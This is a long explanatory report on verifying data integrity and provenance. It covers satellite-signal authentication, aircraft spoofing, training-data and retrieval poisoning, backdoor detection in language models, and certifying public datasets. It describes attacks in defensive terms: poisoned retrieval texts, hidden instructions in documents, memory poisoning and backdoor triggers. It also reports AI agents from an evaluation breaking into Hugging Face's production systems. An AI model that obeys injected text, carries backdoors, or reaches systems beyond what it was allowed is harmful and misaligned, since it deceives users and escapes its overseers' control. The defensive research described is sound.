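The six hours come from the satellites' schedule for broadcasting the public key, and a receiver with an internet connection can download the key instead. The delay matters less after the start because the receiver keeps using the last authenticated orbit data while it remains valid, instead of waiting for each new key. But a car at 100 km/h covers more than 3.5 km in 130 seconds, so its designers have to decide what it may do before the first authenticated position.

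Tall buildings cause further gaps. In *OSNMA*, Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy report tests in Calgary of a prototype by the receiver maker Hexagon. The receiver could authenticate navigation messages 99.87 per cent of the time under open sky, but less than 79 per cent of the time on a drive through the city centre. Nearly all the gaps came from incomplete data rather than failed checks. A vehicle that treated every gap as an attack would have raised false alarms throughout the city centre.

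### Authentic messages and a false position

OSNMA authenticates the content of a navigation message, but a receiver also needs the signal's arrival time to calculate its position. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so even a tiny delay changes the calculated distance to a satellite. An attacker can therefore mislead a receiver by rebroadcasting genuine signals after a delay, without altering the message.

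At a trial in Norway in September 2023, a prototype from Hexagon's team raised an alarm whenever the testers forged navigation data or OSNMA bits. When they rebroadcast genuine signals, it reported the navigation data as authentic while the receiver calculated a false position. Pirsiavash and colleagues point out that OSNMA behaved correctly, because the data had come from the satellites. Their prototype had no separate timing check, which might have exposed the rebroadcast.

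The European Union restricts OSNMA to purposes that do not affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise approved systems complement it. The EU also has no present plans to certify how manufacturers implement OSNMA in receivers. For a self-driving lorry, a valid OSNMA check is therefore evidence of where the orbit data came from, but the manufacturer needs other evidence that the position the receiver calculates is correct, such as agreement with wheel sensors, motion sensors and a map.

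The service is nevertheless in wide use. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must have an OSNMA-equipped tachograph, a device that records driving times. According to the Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection*, standards bodies are also adding OSNMA to the requirements for civil aviation receivers, a first step towards its use in aircraft.

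A planned addition, the Signal Authentication Service, would authenticate the signal that receivers use to measure distance. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) reports that internal tests began on 3 December 2025. The service should make many attacks on timing harder, but the European Union lists it, like OSNMA, as not working in real time.

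### Aircraft signals without authentication

Most airliners broadcast their identity, position, altitude and speed through a system called ADS-B. Controllers and other aircraft can use these messages to follow traffic, but the messages carry no signature or authentication code, so a receiver cannot verify the sender from the message alone. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) warns that an attacker with inexpensive radio equipment can create ghost aircraft or change the identity of real ones. The defences it describes include comparing ADS-B with other data.

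The collision-avoidance system TCAS, which airliners carry as a last resort, has the same weakness. It queries nearby aircraft by radio and estimates their distance from the time they take to reply. If it detects an imminent collision, it orders the pilots to climb or descend, and they must obey at once, even if a controller has instructed them otherwise.

Over three hours on 1 March 2025, ten aircraft approaching Washington's Reagan airport received traffic alerts. Longo, Ratto and colleagues reconstructed the events from radio recordings and public ADS-B data in *Unknown Target* (2026). Eight of the crews received TCAS instructions to change their vertical path, and three aircraft broke off their landings. The supposed intruder stayed at a nearly constant altitude. Several pilots looked for it and saw nothing, and the controller knew of no traffic there.

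The researchers consider the pattern consistent with a deliberate attack, and they reproduced a similar effect on real transponders in a controlled test. But they also cite a letter in which a committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had traced the interference to Secret Service counter-drone equipment near the flight path. That explanation would not involve an attacker, though the FAA had not published its own report when the researchers wrote. The reconstruction is good evidence that TCAS reacted to an aircraft that was not there, but it cannot establish intent.

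Engineers have proposed authentication for these broadcasts. *ADS-B Auth* (2026), an internet draft, would let receivers verify the origin of each ADS-B message. *TBRD* (2025) would apply TESLA, the protocol behind OSNMA, to the identity signals that drones broadcast. The technical standard for those signals already includes an optional signature, but regulations do not require one.

Authentication would expose a ghost aircraft that had no valid key. It would not detect a spoofed position that a real aircraft's navigation receiver had accepted, because the aircraft would sign and broadcast it. FrontierSI's *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* (2026) addresses this second problem by checking positions without relying on the aircraft's own navigation. FrontierSI found inconsistent tracks and strange movements even when the aircraft's integrity indicators looked normal.

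### True records of a manipulated scene

An attacker can also leave the sensor and its messages alone and change what the sensor observes. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a driving system classifies it as a speed limit sign, the camera still records the sign as it now looks. A signature on the image would be valid, as it would be if a signing camera photographed a screen. The signature on a river gauge's reading would also be valid if someone propped up the gauge's float or blocked the pipe that lets river water in.

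More cameras of the same kind give little protection, since they all photograph the same stickers. A second source helps only if the attacker would need a different method to falsify it. For the road sign, that could be a map that lists a stop sign at the junction. For the gauge, it could be a pressure sensor on the river bed, a camera pointed at a painted scale, or the gauges upstream. A tamper switch on the gauge's housing would detect someone opening it, but not someone damming the inlet from outside.

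Independent sources sometimes disagree because the world has changed. A road crew may have replaced the stop sign last week, in which case the camera is right and the map is out of date. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which error is less dangerous. At a junction, a car that stops unnecessarily is usually safer than one that fails to stop when it should, although a sudden stop on a fast road can cause a collision.

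### Retrieved documents and agent memory

Language models have a similar problem with text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Suppose the flood service's duty officers use an assistant that works this way to look up evacuation procedures. If someone adds a document to the collection that gives a town's danger mark as 5.20 m instead of 4.20 m, the assistant may repeat the false figure even though nobody has changed the model.

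Zou, Geng and colleagues measured this risk in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). For each question they attacked, they chose a false answer and wrote five short texts designed to rank highly in the search and lead the model to that answer. With only five of these texts per question among millions of others, the models gave the false answer about 90 per cent of the time.

As with training data, the attack worked even though the poisoned texts were a tiny share of the collection. The reason is simpler here, because the search picks out the few passages closest to the question and the model never sees the millions of others. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already got the texts into the collection, so the 90 per cent figure measures the effect of a successful intrusion, not how likely an intrusion is to succeed.

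Signing the sources can make that intrusion harder. If the assistant retrieves only documents that the emergency service's editors have signed, an outsider has to steal a key or deceive an editor. Signatures help much less with an open wiki, because the site could sign a page that a stranger has just edited. They also do not make a document's contents safe to obey. A genuine report may quote an email that contains hidden instructions, so the software around the model has to limit what the model can do in response to retrieved text.

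An AI agent's stored memory needs the same checks, because a compromise there can persist. If the agent summarises a false web page and saves only the summary, the false statement loses its link to the page. A signature on the memory file would show that the agent wrote the note, but not that the note was true. Each entry should therefore include the source's address and hash, and the date, so that an operator who finds that the page was false can delete every note that came from it. The agent should trust its summary no more than the original page.

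### Slow changes and sudden ones

Monitoring can pick up problems that individual checks miss, but an operator still has to work out the cause. The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change is more likely to be data drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want quick, large effects.

A patient attacker can exploit that rule. Suppose someone who controls gauge 217 lowers its readings by one more millimetre each day. The server estimates the gauge's error by comparing it with its neighbours, and raises an alarm if today's error differs by more than 2 cm from the average of the previous 30 days. That average lags 15.5 days behind, so the difference never exceeds 15.5 mm. After 300 days the gauge reads 30 cm low and no alarm has sounded. Comparison with a fixed reference, such as an inspector's measurement from the day before the attack began,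 would have raised the alarm on day 21.

There are signs of this in aviation too. Avi-Go reports that the airline association IATA has seen spoofing shift from obvious jumps in position to gradual drift. This account is second-hand, but the tactic makes sense for any attacker who knows that the receiver checks for jumps.

The rule also misclassifies sudden natural events as attacks. A cloudburst can raise a small river by two metres in an hour. If the server treated this abrupt and dramatic change as an attack and discarded the readings, it would lose the data the flood service exists to collect. A change of units is just as abrupt, though the NSA counts it as drift.

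The NSA claims only that one cause is "more likely". The speed of a change is a reasonable clue to what an operator should look at first, but it is not enough to decide whether a reading is genuine. For the cloudburst, rainfall radar and the neighbouring gauges are better evidence. For the slow decline, the server needs a reference that does not move with the readings, so someone has to visit the gauge and measure the river from time to time.

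### What to do when a check fails

The NSA advises aborting training after a failed check, but that response often does not suit a live system. Designers therefore have to choose among the options in the table before the system goes into service.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The system has a safe resting state | A train brakes | An attacker can halt the service by sending bad data |
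| Fall back | The system must keep going and has another source | A crew navigates by motion sensors and ground beacons | The other source may be less accurate or share the same fault |
| Continue with a warning | Doubtful information is better than none | The flood service marks its forecast as lacking gauge 217 | People stop heeding frequent warnings |

The right choice also depends on which check failed. A message with an invalid signature could come from anybody, so the server should discard it and proceed as if gauge 217 had sent nothing. If the signature is valid but the level looks implausible, the gauge itself probably sent the strange reading, and the service should find out why. Missing messages are also informative. If four gauges on one river stop reporting during a storm, someone may have cut their connection, or the flood may have carried them away.

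Suppose a correctly signed reading is above the danger mark but disagrees with the neighbouring gauges. Let *p* be the probability that the flood is real, *M* the harm from a missed flood and *F* the harm from a needless evacuation. Ordering an evacuation does less expected harm if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, if *p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*)

If a missed flood is 50 times as harmful as a needless evacuation, the threshold for evacuating is a flood probability of 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Strict integrity checks that discarded every doubtful high reading would make the town less safe. But an attacker who knew about the low threshold could cause repeated needless evacuations until residents stopped leaving. It makes sense to check doubtful readings first, for instance by sending someone to look at the river, and to evacuate without confirmation only when waiting would leave too little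 time.

TCAS reflects a similar judgement. It accepts unauthenticated replies from older transponders because it could not otherwise detect the aircraft carrying them. This choice favours availability, and the false alerts in Washington were one result.

A fallback can also help the attacker. In the Norwegian test, the rebroadcasting attack began with jamming, which made the receiver lose the genuine signals before it picked up the false ones. A receiver that accepts any signal when authentication is missing is no better protected than one without OSNMA. It should instead rely on motion sensors for a limited time and treat the next signal it receives as suspect.

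People need to know the fallback, even when it is built into the equipment. On 3 July 2026, EASA (2026) published a new revision of its safety bulletin on lost or altered satellite navigation, which includes standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use when navigation is affected. A controller who hears the agreed phrase knows to stop relying on the aircraft's broadcast position.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance for industrial plants that CISA and its Australian counterpart issued with other agencies in December 2025, also calls for human oversight and for failsafe mechanisms that keep a faulty AI system from disrupting critical operations. For the flood service, the simple water-level alarm must therefore work when the model is off, and duty officers must be able to issue a warning without the model. An assessor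 can test both during an exercise by disconnecting the model and sending the server a replayed reading, then an implausible one, then none.

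## Looking for manipulated data and limiting its effect

Hashes, signatures and proofs of training do not help if an outsider added 250 poisoned documents to the data before anyone signed it. An assessor who suspects this can read a sample of the data. A developer can filter out suspicious examples, or train the model so that a limited number of bad examples cannot change its answers.

### Reading a random sample

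Suppose 250 documents in a billion are bad. The chance that *n* randomly chosen documents are all good is

(1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^*n*

This falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 12 million, so an assessor would have to read that many documents to have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one bad one. At a minute each, that would take 100 people a year. As in the tests of aeronautical error rates, the required sample size is about three divided by the share of bad items.

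| What is wrong | Share of items | Random items to check |
|---|---|---|
| Careless labelling | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 2,803 false readings in the flood archive | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 250 documents in a billion | 1 in 4 million | 12 million |
| 250 documents in 10 billion | 1 in 40 million | 120 million |

Sampling takes little effort to find common faults but a great deal to find a small attack on web text. Banerjee and Aarne point out that finding such an attack also gets harder as training sets grow, because the number of documents an attacker needs seems to stay about the same.

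An assessor can use a much smaller sample by checking the readings an attacker is likely to have changed. Someone who wants to hide floods has to lower readings taken during floods. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the flood archive, or 280,320 readings, dates from the hours after heavy rain upstream, and all 2,803 false readings are among them. One in 100 of these readings is then false, so a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The assessor has to pick the hours from rainfall records, because the falsified levels look ordinary. This method rarely works for web text, because a backdoor could be in a document on any subject.

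The reader also has to recognise a bad document. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes an audit of Poison Fountain, a self-described source of poisoned training data. Researchers read 322 of its 1,971 valid documents, looking for false facts, broken logic, and invented or misused programming functions. They found at least one defect in 219 documents, or 68 per cent. A reader using the same checklist would have passed the other 103, although some may be harmless. If readers recognise only 68 per cent of bad documents, the sample has to grow from 12 million to nearly 18 million.

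Language models could read that many documents, but they did poorly in the same audit. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The human readers scored 0.92 with one another, while six language models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels.

### How accurate a filter has to be

A filter examines every document, so it doesn't depend on a sample happening to include a poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate a filter would have to be for a model with 5 trillion parameters, which would train on 100 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. They take the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in smaller models and assume an average of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens in total. If the filter lets through one poisoned document in 1,000, the attacker has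 to place 1,000 times as many.

| Poisoned documents the filter catches | Tokens the attacker must place | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287,000 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 287 million | 0.00029% |

The documents in the original experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, not 1,150. With that figure, the last row becomes 420 million tokens, or 0.00042 per cent, which is still a tiny share.

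The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model almost 400 times as large as the largest one tested, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that the filter never removes good data, which Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge is unrealistic.

They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let through enough poison to compromise a model. But the share of the training data is a poor measure of the attacker's work. With the 99.9 per cent filter, the attacker has to place 250,000 documents instead of 250. Graf and colleagues' estimate for comment sections implies that this would take about 190 million attempts on random pages instead of 190,000. So much activity would be harder to hide, and it might be too much for an individual, though perhaps not for a government.

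A filter's catch rate applies only to the kind of poisoned data used in the test, which is a more serious weakness. An attacker who can run the filter can keep rewriting a document until it passes, then produce thousands more like it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping filters secret. They also suggest occasionally planting known bad samples, because a filter that misses them may have been sabotaged.

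An assessor can also test a filter with planted samples. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the filter catches at least 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, the assessor needs to plant about 3,000, and the filter must catch them all. The result holds only for poison that resembles the planted documents. Banerjee and Aarne also cite research in which some poisoned data passed filters that had been set up to detect that kind of poison.

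### False alarms

When bad documents are rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real finds. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a tool that searches documents for hidden instructions to language models. Its developers ran it on all 3,257 papers accepted for a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all by mistake, which is a false-alarm rate of 0.092 per cent.

In a billion documents, that rate would produce about 920,000 false alarms. Even if the tool caught all 250 bad documents, only about one flagged document in 3,700 would be bad. Nobody could carefully review every flagged document, but a developer could delete them all and lose less than a thousandth of the data. A filter with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would delete 100 million good documents.

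Which documents the filter deletes can matter more than how many, as when a cleaning program discards flood peaks as sensor faults.

Developers sometimes measure a detector's false-alarm rate on the wrong data. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects such a mistake in its own first version. The researchers had measured the rate on sessions in which someone had poisoned an AI agent's memory but the attack had failed. When they ran the detector on 4,160 ordinary sessions across 13 models, it raised an alarm in 41.2 per cent of the sessions. It was flagging any session in which the agent looked something up in its memory before sending a message, which agents normally do.

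A detector's best catch rate and its best false-alarm rate may also come from different settings. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) tests a method for detecting poisoned documents among those a language model retrieves. The method caught more than 90 per cent of them on nearly all the models tested, and tuning could bring its false-alarm rate below 10 per cent. At a compromise setting, it caught more than 80 per cent. An assessor should ask for both rates at the setting the developer will use.

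A test on data with no known poison is also worth asking for, because every removal then counts as a false alarm. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports this test for a filter that checks several features of each captioned image. The filter still removed good examples on which several features agreed.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

If poisoned data gets past the filter, the developer may still be able to find the backdoor in the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It works because language models tend to memorise some of their training data, especially the examples that planted a backdoor. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally frame a chat, which can make it repeat fragments of those examples. It then picks out suspicious phrases and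 tests how each one affects the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable.

AI News reports that Microsoft tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. In 41 of them, the trigger always produced the same output, and the scanner detected 36 of these (88 per cent). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

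Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 13. Other recent tests are also small. *Patronus* (2025) reports no false alarms on 15 clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that compares a model's weights with those of clean models. The last column of the table gives the highest false-alarm rate consistent with each result at 95 per cent confidence.

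| Detector | False alarms | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| *Patronus* | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Weight comparison, first version | 2 of 6 | 73% |
| Weight comparison, corrected | 0 of 6 | 39% |

The weight comparison at first wrongly flagged two clean models because its developers had set the alarm threshold using models trained with one set of settings. The two flagged models were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. After the researchers corrected for such differences, the test cleared all six clean models and still caught every backdoored one. An assessor should check that the clean models used to test a detector were trained with settings similar to those of the model being examined.

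Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model built with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The paper then tests the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, though not the complete scanner, by letting the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

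Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one defence among several. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.

A clean result from such a scanner is still useful. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a fixed-output backdoor. If the scanner misses 12 per cent of these backdoors and almost never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 in 800. It is much weaker evidence against backdoors that respond to meaning.

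Developers may also be able to detect when a backdoor activates without finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave, although the experimenters had planted the backdoors themselves.

### What the TrojAI programme found

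The broadest evidence on backdoor detection comes from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast but works best on small models, when similar clean models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach as models grew.

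Detectors that scored well in one test often did not score well in another. In a round on language models, where triggers had to work more than 95 per cent of the time, four detectors perfectly separated the backdoored models from the clean ones. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, less reliable triggers hardly affected the results. But a less reliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker who can try it on thousands of copies of a model.

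False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme, partly because clean models can have weaknesses that behave like backdoors. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural" trojans. For a safety-critical system, these alarms are useful even if there was no attack, because someone could exploit the weakness.

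A developer who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. The programme's methods could weaken backdoors, but Reese and colleagues consider removing them completely without harming normal performance an unsolved problem. They also describe large language models as a "security crisis", because the number of possible text triggers makes traditional detection infeasible. The programme did not cover models above 7 billion parameters.

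### Training many models and taking a vote

A developer who cannot find the bad examples can still limit their effect. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method that works as follows:

1. The developer hashes each training example and uses the result to assign it to one of, say, 1,000 parts.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. When a new input arrives, all 1,000 models vote, and the answer with the most votes wins.

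Each example an attacker inserts falls into one part of the training data, so it can affect only one model. Suppose 700 models classify a picture as a stop sign and 300 as a speed limit sign. At worst, each inserted example switches one vote from stop sign to speed limit sign, which reduces the lead of 400 by two. The attacker therefore needs about 200 insertions to change the result. This holds whatever the inserted examples contain, even if nobody identifies them.

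Deleting an example counts the same as inserting one, but altering an example counts twice because the old version is removed from one part and the new version may be assigned to another, so two models can change their votes. The guarantee therefore covers only about 100 altered examples. If the attacker can change only labels, the developer can assign pictures to parts without using the labels, which raises the limit back to about 200.

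Levine and Feizi's guarantee was much stronger on easy tasks than on hard ones. For at least half the test images, it covered more than 500 insertions or deletions on handwritten digits, but only 20 on German traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Splitting the data leaves each model with few examples to learn from. On a hard task the models then make more mistakes and disagree more often, so the winning answer has a smaller lead.

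According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. The natural trojans that Reese and colleagues describe would violate this condition. A much better guarantee may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this kind of voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its unproven conjecture is true.

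If the flood model's developer assigns individual readings to 1,000 parts at random, 2,803 false readings are enough to reach nearly all the models. If it assigns whole gauges instead, an attacker who controls one gauge can affect only one model, however many readings they falsify. With 400 gauges in 100 parts, a vote of 80 to 20 for issuing a warning would withstand false data from about 30 gauges, but each model would learn from only four gauges and might forecast badly. The developer also has to verify each gauge's signature before assigning its readings, or an intruder could add false readings under many gauges' names.

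### Calculating the worst possible attack

The voting guarantee assumes that one bad example can completely control a model, which is usually too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) calculates the most damage an attacker could do to an ordinary training run. It expresses every training step, the final test and the permitted changes to the data as one set of equations and constraints. A solver then searches for the most damaging changes. If it finishes, it has proved that no attack within the limits does more harm than the one it found.

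The method works only on very small problems so far. The models had a single linear layer, and the three datasets contained 80, 100 and 320 training examples. On the set of 100, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only if the attacker changed five labels or fewer. With six or more, it still gave a valid limit on the damage, but that limit may have been much looser than necessary. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels from 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

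The certificate also applies only to one random seed and one order of the data, so it no longer holds if the developer retrains with a different seed. The method could still suit a small safety component, such as a simple alarm that learns from a few dozen inspected cases.

### Why these guarantees do not cover large language models

The exact method would have to describe every training step of a model with billions of parameters, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve the general problem it involves. Voting scales better but still takes too much compute for pretraining. To withstand 250 inserted documents, the winning answer needs a lead of about 500 votes, so the developer would have to pretrain at least 500 models, each on at most 1/500 of the data, and run all of them for every answer.

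Generated text causes another difficulty. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, but a language model chooses one token at a time, and each token affects the ones after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains that a guarantee for the tenth token is worthless if the attacker can change the third. Voting on whole replies doesn't help much, because 500 models may write 500 slightly different sentences with the same meaning.

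Ghitu and Wicker avoided part of this problem by certifying only the fine-tuning data. They split 50,000 examples of an AI agent calling software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid call. Answering a request on a single GPU took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

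The guarantees for ordinary conversation were much weaker. With 20 parts and models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, one poisoned example could not change about the first eight tokens of a reply. With nine poisoned examples, the guarantee covered only about one token. Ghitu and Wicker also certify a weaker property, that the attacker cannot force one particular harmful reply. This held for at least eight tokens with nine poisoned examples.

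Voting can help even when the guarantee is weak. In a practical attack on 10 per cent of the data, the attacker's highest success rate was 48.9 per cent against a single model and 5.7 per cent against the 20 voting models. But all 20 started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

### When several sources agree

Voting also works with documents. Ghitu and Wicker describe an earlier method in which a language model answers a question from each retrieved document separately, and a program combines the answers. One false document can spoil only one answer, whereas a model that reads all the documents together may follow the false one. The method fails if the attacker supplies most of the documents. In the *PoisonedRAG* experiment, the attackers wrote five texts for each question. If the search returned only those five, the model would give the same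 wrong answer for each.

Agreement is strong evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose the flood service checks a town's danger mark in three documents, each of which has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If each author measured or looked up the mark separately, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 8,000, and even then they would probably not give the same wrong figure. If two of them copied the figure from the third, the chance that all three are wrong is still 5 per cent.

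Hashes can reveal exact copies, and a search for similar wording can find many inexact ones. A shared mistake, such as the same misspelt street name, is also good evidence of copying. But an author who takes a number from another document and puts it in a new sentence leaves hardly any evidence of copying. The assessor then has to ask each publisher where the figure came from and count the original measurements, not the documents.

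Copying also weakens voting during training. If 300 websites reprint one false article with small changes, the copies can land in up to 300 parts. The attacker wrote only one article, but each copy counts as a separate insertion under the guarantee. A developer can reduce this risk by removing near-duplicates first, or by putting every document from the same original source into the same part, as with the gauges.

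Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check one another's work. This protects well against an attacker inside one company, but less well against poisoned data on the public web, because the developers may all have trained on the same pages. TrojAI's evaluators got better results by combining detectors from different teams than by combining several from one team, so differences in method are useful. But an assessor who relies on agreement between two models should first find out how much training data they share.

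## Certifying public records and open datasets from outside

An assessor can make the flood developer hash its archive, hand over its processing log and open its training server for inspection, but nobody can demand the same of Wikipedia's editors or a foreign government. For data like theirs, an outsider has to rely on what the publisher releases, copies that other people happened to keep, and physical evidence of what the data describes.

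### A signed Wikipedia snapshot

Suppose Wikimedia signs its next English snapshot, and a developer wants to train a first-aid assistant on it. The table shows how the five claims apply to the snapshot.

| Claim | What someone could certify | Who could do it | What they would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The file is the one Wikimedia signed | Anyone with the public key | Wikimedia, to guard its private key |
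| Source | Wikimedia published the file, and a named account made each edit | Wikimedia | Its database staff, and whoever is behind each account |
| Processing | Each article is a version that was live when the program copied it | Anyone who compares the file with the public edit history | Wikimedia, not to have altered the history |
| Use | Nothing, because the signature comes before training | Only the developer, with evidence from the training run | Whatever that evidence depends on |
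| Accuracy | The statements on a chosen subject that somebody has checked | Experts in the subject | Their knowledge and the way they chose the statements |

The signature would still be valid if an article gave the wrong dose of adrenaline. It would also reveal little about who entered the dose, because Wikipedia lets people edit without proving their identity.

An article's edit history gives outsiders a check that most web pages lack. Every version has its own number, so a week after the snapshot the developer can look up whether editors have since reversed the version in the file. If they have, the developer can use the corrected version and record the replacement. This removes edits timed to the snapshot once somebody has noticed them, but a plausible false dose that nobody has noticed stays in the file. The history also has some gaps, because administrators can hide old versions from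 public view.

The developer of a first-aid assistant could therefore certify that its file matches the signed snapshot, apart from a list of replaced articles. Clinicians would have to check the medical statements before the developer could certify anything about their accuracy.

### Hosted datasets after the Hugging Face breach

Someone who downloads a dataset from Hugging Face has to trust the hub as well as the person who uploaded the data. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the hub's production systems, and users needed to know whether the agents had altered anything there.

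Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It makes a stronger claim about the company's own software, describing the published packages and container images as "verified clean". A company can truthfully report no evidence of tampering after only a superficial search, so an assessor needs to know how it searched.

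Hugging Face recovered a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. It used language models to reconstruct the timeline from it, identify which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It also brought in outside forensic specialists. In its disclosure, the company did not explain how it verified its packages or mention any comparison of hosted datasets with earlier copies.

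Hugging Face was more definite in a later report. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the report's summary, which states that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. Hugging Face concluded that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the 23-page report.

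In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on a personal blog, Dubach explains the limits of Hugging Face's findings. The agents obtained write permissions, but Hugging Face found that no unauthorised code change or package had shipped, and it found no database writes from the machines it examined. Dubach points out that the absence of an unauthorised package does not mean the agents could not have made one. The database finding also covers only the machines examined.

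The company's account is credible because the company disclosed the breach within days and later published corrections, including one that weakened its description of the five datasets. But it had a commercial interest in finding the hosted data intact, and outsiders cannot repeat an investigation of its internal logs.

Outsiders can check individual datasets without those logs. By Dubach's account, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and the company cut them off on 13 July. A developer who downloaded a dataset in June can hash that copy and the version now on the site. If the hashes match, the current version is the same as the June one. The uploader can do the same with the original files.

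A developer who first downloaded the dataset on 12 July has no earlier copy to compare it with. They should ask the uploader for a hash through a channel other than the hub and check the July files against it. If the uploader cannot be reached, the claim that the data is unchanged depends on Hugging Face's investigation, and a certificate should state this.

Users could also pool their old copies. If 300 randomly chosen datasets all matched their old copies, users could be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the hub's datasets had changed. However, this check could miss an intruder who poisoned only one medical dataset.

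### Estonia's registers

An official or database administrator may have access to a government register for years, much longer than the agents had at Hugging Face. Estonia has used a hashing system called KSI, from the company Guardtime, to protect state registers since 2012. They include registers of property, businesses and inheritance. The system works as follows:

1. When a register adds or changes a record, it hashes the record and sends only the hash to the KSI service.
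2. Every second, the service combines all the hashes it has received into a Merkle tree.
3. The service sends back a token for each record. The token contains a hash chain, the same kind of proof that ties one reading to the flood archive's root.
4. The service adds the root to a second tree, called the calendar, which has one leaf for every second.
5. At intervals, the operator publishes the root of the calendar, including in printed newspapers.

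To check a property record from 2019, a verifier hashes it, follows the hash chain in its token and compares the result with the value printed in a 2019 newspaper. If an administrator has since changed the owner's name, the two values won't match. The administrator could get a new token for the altered record, but it would have today's date. A backdated token would have to lead to the value printed in 2019, which would require breaking the hash function. Guardtime itself can't change newspapers that are already in libraries. For a record newer than the latest newspaper, the verifier has to rely on the operator's own signature.

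Estonia's government calls this system a blockchain, though one company's service builds the hash trees. Publishing the root hashes in newspapers limits how much a verifier has to trust that company.

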